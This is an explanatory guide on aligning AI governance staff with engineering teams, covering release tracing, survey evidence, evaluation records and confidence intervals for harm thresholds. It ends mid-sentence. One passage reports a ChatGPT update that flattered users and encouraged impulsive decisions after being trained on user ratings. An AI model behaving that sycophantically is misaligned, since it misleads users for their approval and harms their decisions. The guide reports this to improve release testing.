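# How AI governance staff and engineers can work together: engineering priorities, development pressure and effective oversight

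## What governance staff and technical teams each do

AI governance inside a company is the work of deciding which rules an AI system must follow and checking that it does. Companies that build or use AI usually give this work to one group and the building to another. Researchers, engineers, data scientists and product managers make up the technical team, which builds, tests and runs the system. Governance staff work in legal, policy, risk, privacy, compliance or responsible AI, the industry's term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. They interpret the law, write the company's own rules and review projects against them.

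Many governance staff came to AI from privacy work. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) found that half of AI governance professionals sit in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, based on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff. The IAPP's later *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* reports that 68% of privacy professionals have taken on AI governance duties. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, acknowledges that surveying mostly privacy people "introduces a little bias". In a May 2026 AdExchanger interview, *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, she says the job ranges from turning principles into rules and setting up committees to testing systems for bias and security weaknesses, and that companies have no consistent model for organising it.

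### One product from start to finish

Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million customers, runs an assistant that answers people who ask where their new bank card is. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it on OpenAI's large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and reply in ordinary language). Nubank employees wrote the paper about their own product, so it is better evidence of how such work is done than of how effective the controls are.

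A project begins with choosing a problem to solve and a way to measure success. Nubank's team tracked customer satisfaction, which it asked about straight after each conversation, and the self-service rate, the share of requests that customers resolve without a human agent. Passing every difficult or angry customer to a person can raise satisfaction, but it lowers the self-service rate. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for companies building on its Claude models, advises developers to set targets with the support department. It suggests that the assistant should handle 70–80% of enquiries alone and recognise at least 95% of the cases that need a human. So product, engineering and support staff make these choices. If governance staff are involved this early, they ask whether the company should build the system at all and how closely to monitor it. Fuelle and Sentinella report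 that Boston Consulting Group draws up an initial picture of the risks before a project starts, and that Mastercard's governance team, which includes lawyers and data scientists, screens AI initiatives and sends any that are potentially high-risk to a council of senior leaders.

Nubank next needed data to test the assistant. It used real conversations, and three operations analysts who knew the delivery business labelled each one with a verdict by majority vote. A few hundred good labels were enough for a useful test. Support conversations contain addresses and account details, so privacy and legal staff have a clear reason to be involved at this step. Nubank masks or removes identifying details, limits and audits access to the logs, and has contracts that forbid its model suppliers to train on its data. Gupta and colleagues present these measures as features of the system and do not say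 who decided on them. In the catalogue of roles in *AI Application Operations* (2026), legal staff review data-use policies and assess legal risk.

At this stage, Nubank's team configured a model instead of training one. They wrote the material that the model reads before it replies: instructions about its role and limits, step-by-step routines adapted from the procedures for human agents, reply templates, and descriptions of the tools it may use, which could look up a customer's profile, check a delivery and order a replacement card. Each component has its own version number, so an engineer can change one step of one routine without changing the rest. Engineers also choose the model, which Anthropic presents as a trade-off among cost, accuracy and response time. Much of what governance staff care about is in this material, since the compliance limits are lines in the instructions. An edit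 that looks small can also turn the assistant into a different kind of product. The first version could only search help pages or hand the customer to a person, while a later one could reissue a card by itself.

Then the team evaluates each version with a fixed set of tests. Nubank had five, covering matters such as failed card reissues, checks on delivery data and the length of replies. A second language model marked the results, following instructions that the team had tuned against the analysts' verdicts. The tuning raised the marker's accuracy on the delivery-data test from 58% to 73%. Across the four tests for which Gupta and colleagues report results, the marker still disagreed with the analysts in 11–27% of cases after tuning. All five tests concern the quality of service. If governance staff want to know whether the assistant serves some groups of customers worse than others, somebody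 has to ask for a test of that and find labelled examples for it.

Versions that score at least as well as the current one go out to 1% of traffic, then to more, while the technical team compares them with the old system on live customers. The card assistant gained 37 percentage points in satisfaction and 29 in self-service. The technical team uses these results to decide whether to widen the release. Governance staff typically act as approvers or testers at this stage. At TELUS, a Canadian communications company described in Fuelle and Sentinella's report, any employee can join a group that tries to break AI tools before the company releases them.

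After release, engineers watch satisfaction, errors and how often conversations go to humans. Nubank logs every use of a tool, masks the sensitive fields and keeps the records for as long as the law requires, so that an engineer investigating a fault and a compliance officer checking a complaint can work from the same log. The assistant also keeps changing after release. When the team moved it from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, it stopped looking up customer data before answering unless told to, so the team had to add a line to its instructions. A governance review held only at launch would have missed this change. Nubank runs the full set of tests before any change of model.

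Companies differ in who makes the final decision at each of these steps. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) provides a grid for recording who decides, with the people involved along one side and the stages of development along the other. The cells are blank because the right entries depend on the system.

### Three levels of rules

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, distinguish three levels at which people make and apply rules for AI. At the industry level, legislators and standards bodies write laws and standards. At the organisation level, a company turns these into policies and management procedures. At the team level, developers may or may not apply them in their daily work. For example, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. A company might respond with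 a policy that all its chatbots identify themselves. Someone on the technical team then has to write the greeting and check that it is still there after the next redesign.

A company's AI policy may not reach the developers who have to apply it. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied a startup with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. The startup was certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate shows that an organisation has procedures for governing AI, but the AI Act sets duties for each system, covering what the system must log, how the company must document it and what users must learn about it. Developers at a certified company may know nothing of those duties. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos call the gap between a company's AI policy and a development team's daily work the "last mile" challenge,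 after the delivery business, where reaching each front door is disproportionately hard compared with setting up the network. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems, uses "policy-to-code gap" for the part of the problem that lies in turning principles such as fairness into software controls.

Two other terms describe how a company can end up there. A silo is a group whose information, goals and decisions rarely reach the groups that depend on them. Governance staff are in a silo if they learn of the card-reissue tool from a press release. Out-of-step governance means rules or reviews whose timing, unit or wording does not match how the team develops the system. An annual review has the wrong timing for an assistant whose instructions change every week. A form that asks only about "the model" has the wrong unit when the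 risky change was a new tool. A rule that the assistant must "be fair" has wording that nobody can test. *Operationalizing Responsible AI* points out that rules that once fitted can also become outdated when the models, the data or the conditions of use change.

Governance and development can be poorly aligned even when the teams do not work in silos. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a company where governance staff actively coached developers and gave them templates, workflows and training, but the developers largely ignored all of it.

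### Building a model and buying one

Nubank deploys other companies' models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These two kinds of company have different things to govern. A frontier developer's technical team chooses the training data, trains the model, saves versions of it along the way (checkpoints) and tests what it can do. Its governance staff have to think about uses that nobody has built yet, including harmful ones. A deployer's governance staff have a narrower question to answer, which is how their company's assistant will affect its customers. But they have fewer ways to answer it, because they cannot inspect the training and must rely on contracts, their own tests and control over the assistant's instructions and tools.

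Model developers and their business customers each see only part of the system. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, note that developers may have no access to the real-world user data that their customers hold, while the customers know little about the design decisions inside the model. A supplier that wants to check its system for bias may need sensitive data that belongs to another company. Legal duties can also be hard to divide. The startup that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied trained no models of its own, and its developers struggled to work out what the AI Act's article on data governance required of them.

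### The claim and the evidence

The hypothesis to test is that oversight works better when governance staff understand the technical team's objectives, tools and constraints. If so, teaching a reviewer how the card assistant works should change what the reviewer catches and what the team then does, even if the reviewer gains no new powers. A rival hypothesis is that governance staff lack authority and resources, not understanding. In that case, a reviewer who understands everything but cannot delay a release will change very little.

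Surveys of governance staff give some support to both. Fuelle and Sentinella report that the IAPP's respondents cited two obstacles most often, each at 49%: poor understanding of AI and its underlying technologies, and poor understanding within the organisation of its governance obligations. The lack of understanding therefore seems to be mutual. Respondents also cited too few resources for the work (37%), no representation at senior levels (35%) and tight budgets (32%). Only 15% said that the governance team was siloed. These are opinions, though, and Credo AI, which co-produced the report, sells governance software.

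The broadest evidence comes from a review by Deng and colleagues, published in August 2026, which covers 161 studies of responsible-AI work in industry. They began with 45 papers they already knew and ran keyword searches in four computer-science databases. They also searched more general collections such as Web of Science and PubMed, reading only the first 300 results of each query, and then followed citations backwards and forwards until they found no new papers. They included peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to August 2025 that studied industry practitioners empirically, for example through interviews or surveys, and excluded papers that only proposed a tool. The search was wide, but it started from the reviewers' own area of the field. All nine had published papers that qualified, and five of them work at Microsoft Research.

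Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers, with 27 participants on average. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, some of them alongside interviews. Three used contextual inquiry, which involves observing people at work, and two used controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn what practitioners find frustrating, but a poor way to learn whether a better-informed reviewer would have made a product safer, because nobody in the interview has seen the alternative.

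Counting papers does not settle the matter either. Deng and colleagues give the same figure, more than 120, for papers reporting gaps in knowledge and training and for papers reporting that companies put responsible-AI work behind other development, though they call weak organisational support "perhaps the most salient challenge". The count for knowledge and training is also broader than the claim at issue, because it includes papers about engineers who do not understand fairness measures as well as lawyers who do not understand engineering.

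There is least research where it would be most useful. Most of the studies concern older, predictive machine learning, such as models that score loan applicants, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI, which produces text or images. They list frontier laboratories among the settings that still need study. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. Researchers have also studied machine-learning engineers, responsible-AI specialists and designers much more than the legal, policy, compliance and procurement staff who do most of the governing.

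## How to tell that governance is out of step with development

Besides the mismatches of timing, unit and wording, governance can fail because a team avoids the forms or fills them in afterwards. All four problems show up in ordinary records such as calendars, version histories and the dates on forms, so a company can check for them before anyone assigns blame.

### Signs of a mismatch

A review comes too late if it starts after the technical team has settled the choices a reviewer would question. Reviewers can tell from the answers they get. Early in a project, an engineer who hears that a data source looks risky can suggest another. Two months later, the engineer replies that analysts have labelled the data, the supplier has a signed contract and the sales team has told customers the launch date. Late reviewers therefore tend to ask for things the team can still add, such as a notice to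 users or another document. One way to check is to read a year of review comments and count how many changed the data, the model or the tools, and how many changed only text.

Governance staff are approving the wrong unit if they approve a model and the team then changes its instructions, data, tools or version every week. They can spot this by comparing the approval register with the version history. If the register has one entry for an assistant and the history has sixty later changes, either none of those changes mattered or nobody checked, and governance staff should be able to say which. Deng and colleagues note that practitioners struggle to keep documentation up to date when models change quickly. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) argues that approval committees could keep up with quarterly software releases but not with the continuous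 deployment of AI agents, systems that carry out several steps with little human involvement. The companies surveyed expect to run an average of 1,661 agents each by 2027.

If nobody can say at which step of the work a rule applies, its wording is the problem. One test is to ask two engineers separately when they would apply the rule and what they would show as proof, and see whether they give different answers or none. In more than 100 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, researchers found that policies, guidelines and tools were too abstract to apply in real development. In one of these studies, a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe, Bughin attributed the difficulty largely to guidelines from big technology companies that do not correspond to particular stages of development. Interviewees in several studies from 2024 and 2025 had the same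 trouble with their own companies' policies. Existing tools and processes are mostly for checking a model's outputs, and teams get little help with earlier work such as labelling data.

The figure of 100 includes studies of academic toolkits as well as company rules, so it does not measure how many companies have badly worded policies. A company-wide policy needs general rules because it covers systems that have little in common, but those rules become a problem if nobody has the job of making them specific.

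Signs that teams aren't using governance forms properly include forms last edited after the release, blank sections, the same paragraph in five different projects, and "not applicable" with no reason. They are easy to see but hard to interpret, because the paperwork looks the same whether the form is badly designed or the team has no time or interest.

### An organisation whose teams ignored the forms

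In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nadia Nahar and six colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University describe working with a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI practices. They planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but concluded that better templates would not help much because the teams were barely using the existing ones.

Between April and November 2023, the researchers spent roughly 22 hours observing three governance team meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a member of the governance team and a data scientist. They also interviewed two people from the governance team and three data scientists, talked informally with two developers, and took more than 50 pages of notes.

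One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation in a template for describing a system's design, and completed only the part about tracing data sources, which helped with her current task. In the project meetings that governance staff could attend, responsible AI came up once, in passing, and the teams treated it as a small risk compared with missing a client's deadline. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made them mandatory. Another team completed the templates, but afterwards and only to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none.

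Nahar and her colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of motivation. The data scientists saw responsible AI as abstract and remote from their own work. The researchers suspect that news coverage had taught the data scientists to equate it with gender or racial bias, so they saw no concerns, even about privacy or safety, in projects that didn't involve gender or race. The researchers then tested whether vivid stories of harm would engage such people better.

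Their notes fit other explanations too. The data scientist who filled in one section and skipped two may not have cared about fairness, or the skipped sections may have been worded in a way that didn't connect to the step she was working on. The developer waiting for a mandate was describing a lack of authority behind the forms. Bad timing is a weaker explanation, at least for the project meetings, because governance staff were included in them and the subject still hardly came up.

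The researchers acknowledge most of the study's limits. They observed only meetings and working sessions, and developers may have discussed risks in other terms at other times. The organisation did not allow recording, so the findings depend on the researchers' notes and how they interpreted them. It had also enlisted the researchers to strengthen its governance, which could have affected what the data scientists were willing to tell them. The most important limit is that they studied only one organisation. Colleagues elsewhere had told them similar stories, but they advise caution in generalising. Their account helps readers know what signs to look for, but it doesn't show how often those signs occur.

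### What the 2026 surveys measure

Surveys cover many more companies in much less detail. In September 2026, the professional-services firm EY (2026) announced that companies' processes and controls were not keeping pace with their use of AI. It had surveyed 202 senior AI executives. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), a short commentary by a governance consultant, reports that they worked at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 98% of the executives said their organisation had a formal AI governance policy, and 47% said it had bypassed its governance process for an urgent deployment. Almost all the executives who reported a bypass therefore also reported having a formal policy.

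The 47% counts a company that skipped one review in five years the same as one that skips a review every week, so it does not show what share of deployments escaped review. The descriptions of the figure also differ. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, describes it as bypassing governance to deploy AI faster, while Neely describes it as bypassing governance "at some point" to meet a deadline. An urgent deployment could be a security fix, and a deadline could be a trade fair. Even if EY had picked its 202 respondents at random, sampling error alone would be about seven percentage points in either direction.

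IBM (2026), with Oxford Economics, surveyed 2,000 chief information officers, chief technology officers and their peers in 19 industries between January and April. In the survey, 77% said AI adoption is outpacing governance capabilities at their organisations, and 70% said teams are deploying technology faster than IT can track. Both figures reflect technology leaders' views. The 70% figure covers technology in general, not just AI, and concerns only what the IT department can see. The 77% figure doesn't show how far governance lags, since one executive may mean that a policy is a month out of date and another that there is no policy for agents at all.

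OneTrust, which sells governance software, worked with the polling company Sapio Research to survey 1,200 senior decision-makers in eight markets in June and July 2026, all at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million. EconoTimes reports that 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the previous year. One affected initiative is not many for a large company with dozens, and a requirement that complicates a project may be working as intended. A more informative result is that a third of respondents said staff had turned to unapproved AI because the approved route took too long. If they are right about the employees' reasons, slow governance leads some staff to bypass it.

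All three firms have something to sell, and findings that governance is too weak or too slow help them sell it. EY's *Know Your AI* (2023) is a service page that promises clients they can "move faster and scale responsibly". OneTrust calls itself "the AI-ready governance platform" in *Organizations Are Spending Almost 40% More Time on AI Risk YoY* (2025), a press release for an earlier survey. IBM sells AI and consulting, and its study recommends building controls into AI systems in place of manual approval.

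The answers may still be true. Executives have little reason to invent a breach of their own rules, so the EY result is decent evidence that bypassing happens at large companies with formal policies. Surveys of this kind are much weaker evidence about causes. IBM reports 25% fewer incidents at organisations that embed control in their AI systems, but those organisations may also be better run in other ways. None of the three surveys can show whether the skipped or delayed reviews would have caught anything, so a company has to look at its own releases to find out.

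### Tracing the last ten releases

A release here means any change that reached users, including a new model version, edited instructions, a new data source or wider permissions for an existing tool. Take the last ten from the technical team's deployment log. The governance register would leave out the releases that nobody reviewed. Then one person from each side goes through the calendars, tickets and version history for each release and writes down:

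1. The date of first governance contact, meaning the first day on which someone in governance knew enough about the plan to object to it. A line in a company newsletter does not count.
2. The date on which each key choice became costly to reverse. The key choices are usually the purpose, the data, the model or supplier, the system's permissions and the tests.
3. The waiting time, with separate figures for days in a queue, days when a reviewer was working and days when the reviewer was waiting for the team.
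4. Every change that reached users without review, including changes made after approval.
5. Every exception, with the name of the person who granted it, the conditions attached and whether anyone met them.

The second item takes some judgement. A workable rule is to count a choice as hard to undo once reversing it would take more than a week of work or break a promise to someone outside the team. The technical team should settle these dates before anyone looks up when governance staff were first contacted. Otherwise, people who already know that a review was late may move the dates to excuse it or make it look worse.

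The delay for each choice is the date of first contact minus the date on which the choice became hard to reverse. A delay of 12 days means that governance staff arrived 12 days too late to influence the choice easily, and a delay of –12 days means that they had 12 days to spare. Neely also suggests asking when a review last changed a decision to deploy.

Different patterns call for different responses. If governance staff consistently arrive late but the queue is short, hiring more reviewers will not help, because the team is contacting them too late. If they hear early but the form then sits in the queue for a month, there are probably too few of them. Many changes after approval suggest that the approval covers the wrong unit. If reviewers arrived in time, understood the system, objected and were overruled, they lack authority, and teaching them more about engineering will not solve that.

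A sample of ten releases can reveal a habit of skipping review, but it can't rule one out. If a team skips review for one release in four, a random ten will still contain no skipped review about 6% of the time. A team that releases daily will get through ten in two weeks, so it should draw its sample from a whole quarter and include the largest changes. A list of releases also leaves out projects that the company cancelled. Some of those cancellations may be governance's best work, so the cancelled projects belong in a separate list.

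### One release as an illustration

In an invented example, an online retailer's support assistant answers questions, and the technical team wants to release a version that also pays refunds. Company policy requires AI systems to "treat customers fairly". Governance staff approved the assistant's model the previous autumn.

| Date (2026) | Event | Entry in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The product manager sets the goal: refunds of up to €50 without a human | Work begins |
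| 16 March | The company signs a one-year contract with a new model supplier | Supplier becomes costly to change |
| 30 March | Engineers finish connecting the assistant to the payment system | Permissions become costly to change |
| 8 April | Analysts finish labelling 400 test conversations, without noting which customers write in a second language | Tests become costly to change |
| 14 April | The team submits the review form, with "not applicable" under fairness | First governance contact |
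| 5 May | A reviewer opens the form and asks whether customers writing in a second language get fewer refunds | 21 days in the queue |
| 7 May | The team cannot tell, and relabelling would take two weeks. A director allows the launch if the test follows within 30 days of it | Exception |
| 11 May | The assistant starts paying refunds | Release |
| 19 May | An engineer raises the limit to €150 by editing one line of the instructions | Change without review |
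| 28 May | The team moves to the supplier's newer model | Change without review |
| 10 June | The 30 days end and nobody has run the test | Exception overdue |

Governance staff arrived 29 days too late for the choice of supplier, 15 days too late for the permissions and 6 days too late for the tests. The form then sat in a queue for 21 of the 70 days between the start of work and the release.

The technical team would probably blame the queue, and they would be partly right. If a reviewer had opened the form on 14 April, there would have been 27 days until the launch, enough time to relabel the conversations and repair the tests. But a faster review would have changed little else, because the contract and the connection to the payment system were already settled.

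The problem with the two changes in May was what the approval covered, since the team treated approval of the assistant as permission to change its refund limit and its model. A reviewer who understood the system well enough to know that the limit was a single line of text could have tied the approval to a limit of €50. That understanding would have helped less on 7 May, when the director launched even though the reviewer had asked a good question.

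### Whether there is a gap to measure

Ruster and Davis (2025) object to this view, arguing that principles and practice develop together rather than being separated by a gap. The phrase "last mile" implies that the rule is already finished and someone only has to deliver it. If they are right, people partly work out what a rule means by applying it, and what they learn can change the rule. For example, nobody had worked out what "treat customers fairly" meant for language until a reviewer looked at a refund tool and asked.

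There is some evidence that this happens. Deng and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Madaio and colleagues, which found that data scientists and product managers were rewriting the items on fairness checklists and building them into the tools they already used. Earlier studies had found that such checklists were rarely part of daily work. An auditor who compared these teams' checklists with the official version would record a deviation, although the teams were taking the checklist more seriously than before.

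Given this objection, a difference between the written rule and the team's practice is no longer a sign of trouble by itself. Whoever does the trace has to ask why the team departed from the rule and whether governance staff learned of it. The trace also needs a sixth entry for any change to a rule or form that came out of the release. If the review form hasn't changed after ten releases, either it was very good to begin with or the people who maintain it aren't hearing what the teams learned.

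People can also use this argument to excuse too much. A team that deletes the fairness question because it delays the launch has also adapted the rule, and a company cannot adapt a legal duty because its engineers find it awkward. The data scientist who skipped two sections of her template had changed it in practice, but governance staff could learn from this only if they noticed and asked her why. A reasonable test is whether the person responsible for the rule agreed to the change and can say what now protects the people the old version protected. At the retailer, that person could agree to drop the general fairness section for refund tools and require a comparison of refund rates by language instead. If the team on the next refund project submits the old form with "not applicable" in the same box, the rule and the practice are not developing together.

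## What governance staff need to know about technical work

Governance staff need to know details such as the retailer's one-line refund limit, but not everything an engineer knows. They need to know the team's objectives so they can decide which test results should block a release, its tools so they can decide what evidence to ask for, and its constraints so they can decide what a rule can reasonably require.

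### What technical teams aim for

A technical team usually works towards several targets at once. Task performance is how often the system does its job correctly. Latency is how long the user waits for a reply. Cost is mostly what the model's supplier charges for the text it processes, or the price of the computers if the company runs its own model. Reliability is whether the system keeps working correctly over time. The team usually has a promised launch date to meet as well.

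Governance is rarely an engineering team's top priority. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that build AI agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents already in use or on trial. In the survey, 38% of practitioners ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. These figures cover only first choices, so they leave out teams that ranked compliance a close second, and many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks. Most practitioners had built their agents to raise productivity (80%), and few to reduce risk (12%). Teams can measure time saved within days, but a reduction in risk takes much longer to show, so a governance goal without a metric is at a disadvantage.

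Targets also conflict. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from spring 2026 involving the company's programming assistant. The longer a model reasons, the better its answers tend to be, but the user waits longer and uses up more of a paid allowance. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had waited so long that the screen seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse answers and much shorter waits. Users complained that the assistant had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The model had stayed the same, so a reviewer who approves only models would not have reviewed the change. In an assistant that gives medical information, the same setting could affect how often it gives bad advice.

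A reviewer who understands these trade-offs can also question them, for example when a team objects that a safety check would make the system too slow, as teams sometimes do. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and only 5 of the 20 interviewed teams needed real-time replies. Two extra seconds would spoil a voice assistant but make no difference to an agent that prepares insurance paperwork overnight. Most of the interviewed teams also considered running costs negligible compared with the salaries of the experts whose time the agent saves.

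Reliability needs a careful definition, because a demonstration can make an unreliable system look good. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses the word only for results from repeated attempts under fixed conditions. If attempts are independent, an agent that completes a task correctly 90% of the time will complete five such tasks without a mistake only 59% of the time.

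The most damaging conflicts arise when a team's favourite measure improves while something the team does not measure gets worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release of a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and people tend to like agreement. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

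At the time, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress, and it had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model discouraged it. The company has since committed to treating such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative. A governance officer looking at a list of tests should ask which results would stop the release, and what happens when an experienced tester disagrees with the results.

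### What the team's tools record

Much of the evidence a reviewer needs is already in software that the team uses every day.

| Tool | What it does | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Stores every change to code and instructions, with its author, date and a unique identifier | What changed after approval, and who changed it |
| Experiment tracking | Records the settings, data and scores of each training or tuning run | How many versions the team tried before the one it reports |
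| Evaluation software | Runs a set of tests and keeps the questions, answers and marks | Whether the answers support the reported score |
| Automated build-and-test pipeline | Tests each change and stops those that fail | Whether a required test ran on this version |
| Feature flags | Switch a function on or off for chosen users without a new release | Who had the function and when, and who can switch it off |
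| Staged rollout | Gives a new version to a small share of users first | What the team watched, and what would have made it stop |
| Production logs | Record what the system did for real users | Whether failures in use resemble failures in tests |

Asking for these records is usually better than asking the team to fill in another form. The records exist whether or not anyone expects a review, they are harder to alter afterwards to look better, and sharing them takes the team less time.

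An evaluation log is much more useful if it shows exactly what was tested and the purpose of each run. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends recording the model version, the supplier, the identifier of the test code and all the settings, and labelling each run as debugging, development or final testing. The label matters because if a team adjusts its instructions to the model until they work on a set of questions, and then reports its score on the same questions, the score will be too high. The guide calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes", and recommends keeping some questions back for the final test. A reviewer can check for this without reading any code, by looking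 in the log for runs on the final questions before the last change to the instructions.

An automated pipeline can catch only the problems its tests check for. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning at every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews had missed the bug, as had several kinds of automated test and the employees who used the product. In April, Anthropic added a line to the assistant's instructions that limited the length of its replies. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, but a wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line. It now runs a broad set of tests for every change to those instructions.

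Some teams will have no evaluation log to show. Three quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers, and relied instead on user feedback, trials comparing two versions on live users, and monitoring. If a governance form requires benchmark scores, such a team will leave the field blank or improvise a number. The reviewer would do better to ask how the team decides that a new version is good enough, and then look at the records behind that decision.

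Staged rollout and the ability to restore the previous version can justify a lighter review before release, but only if restoring it is quick. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to fully restore the previous version of ChatGPT. A retailer can switch off a refund tool in seconds with a feature flag, though it may never recover the refunds already paid. Someone can also use a flag to turn on a function for every customer without creating a new version to review, so an approval should state which flag settings it covers.

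### What limits the team

Testing uses computing budget and, often more importantly, people's time. If two people each spend two minutes marking every answer, a test with 1,000 answers takes about 67 hours of work. Teams in regulated fields told Pan and colleagues that they had spent months collecting and labelling test data because no public data existed. If a rule requires one of these teams to produce a new test set within a week, the team can comply only by making a poor one.

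Governance staff write some of the rules that limit which data engineers can use. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults at Anthropic made some of its models' answers worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company's privacy controls restrict engineers' access to users' conversations, especially ones that users have not reported. The controls protected users, but they also kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to find the faults. Fairness testing raises the same conflict, because a team cannot compare results for two groups of customers if privacy rules forbid it to record who belongs to which. Staff who require fairness tests and also write the privacy rules need to explain how a team can comply with both, perhaps by using a small sample of volunteers' data that only two named people can open.

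Newcomers find variable outputs harder to get used to. A language model generates text by choosing each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026) points out that even at zero, where the model should always choose the most likely word, the same input can produce different outputs because of differences in hardware, how the supplier groups requests and how its interface behaves. A reviewer therefore learns very little from trying a worrying question once and getting a good answer.

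Small differences between test scores often don't show that one model is better. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, notes that a two-point gap between two models on a few thousand questions is frequently within the range of chance. When it reanalysed a public ranking, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. If a release rule requires a new version to score "at least as well" as the old one but does not say how large a difference counts, the team may reject a good version or accept a slightly worse one by chance.

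Most teams also depend on a model they do not control. Of the 20 teams in the interviews by Pan and colleagues, 17 used models whose inner workings the supplier keeps private. A newer model can break a system tuned to its predecessor, and one team kept old models running alongside the new ones for this reason. An article for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and governance specialists, recommends "version pinning", which means staying on a named version of an outside component until the company has checked the next one. But suppliers retire old models. Requiring every system to use the latest model could therefore cause failures, while requiring a three-month review for any change of model could leave a team with a model that its supplier no longer offers.

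After every such change, someone has to decide which tests to repeat. A test result applies only to the checkpoint or configuration tested, and testing the parts separately does not show how the whole will behave. The changes that went into OpenAI's flattering model had each looked beneficial separately, but the company's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination. However, if a team changes its assistant every week, spending 67 hours marking answers each time would occupy nearly two people full time. Governance staff have to decide which changes require the full test, and they need to know how much work it takes to decide sensibly.

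### A badly written threshold

Suppose the retailer's policy states that "harmful answers must stay below 3%". The team tries 200 prompts, finds four harmful answers (2%) and reports a pass.

The 2% is only an estimate of how the assistant will behave with customers. Another 200 prompts might produce one harmful answer or eight. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended that AI researchers report such ranges, which most published test scores lacked at the time.

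The usual textbook formula gives a range of 0.1% to 3.9% here. It relies on an approximation, based on the central limit theorem, that works poorly in small tests. If the team had found no harmful answers, the formula would have given a range of 0% to 0%, even though 200 good answers can't prove that the assistant never fails. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval instead.

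Wilson's method starts from a possible true rate and checks whether the observed result would be surprising if that rate were correct. Take 5%. With 200 prompts, the team would then expect ten harmful answers, and the standard error, which measures how much the observed rate typically varies by chance, would be √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or 1.54 percentage points. The observed 2% is 3 points below 5%, which is 1.95 standard errors. The cut-off for a 95% interval is 1.96, so a true rate of 5% is just about compatible with the result. The interval consists of all the rates that pass this check, and its two ends are:

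(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.02), n is the number of prompts (200) and z is the cut-off (1.96). The interval is centred on 2.9% with a margin of 2.1 points, so it runs from about 0.8% to 5.0%. Because that range includes 3%, the result does not establish whether the true rate is above or below 3%.

To find out how many prompts would be enough, set the upper end to 3% and solve for n:

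n = z² × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ (0.03 − p)²

The team would need about 1,120 prompts if the observed rate is 2%, about 280 if it is 1%, and almost 4,500 if it is 2.5%. The further the rate is below the limit, the fewer prompts the team needs to show that the system is under it.

The original wording makes it easy for a bad system to pass. An assistant with a true rate of 4% would still show fewer than 3% harmful answers in about 19% of tests with 200 prompts. If the team may try again with new prompts whenever it fails, it has a 64% chance of passing within five attempts. The wording also leaves out what counts as harmful, which prompts to use, which version to test and who marks the answers. A usable version of the rule would settle all of this:

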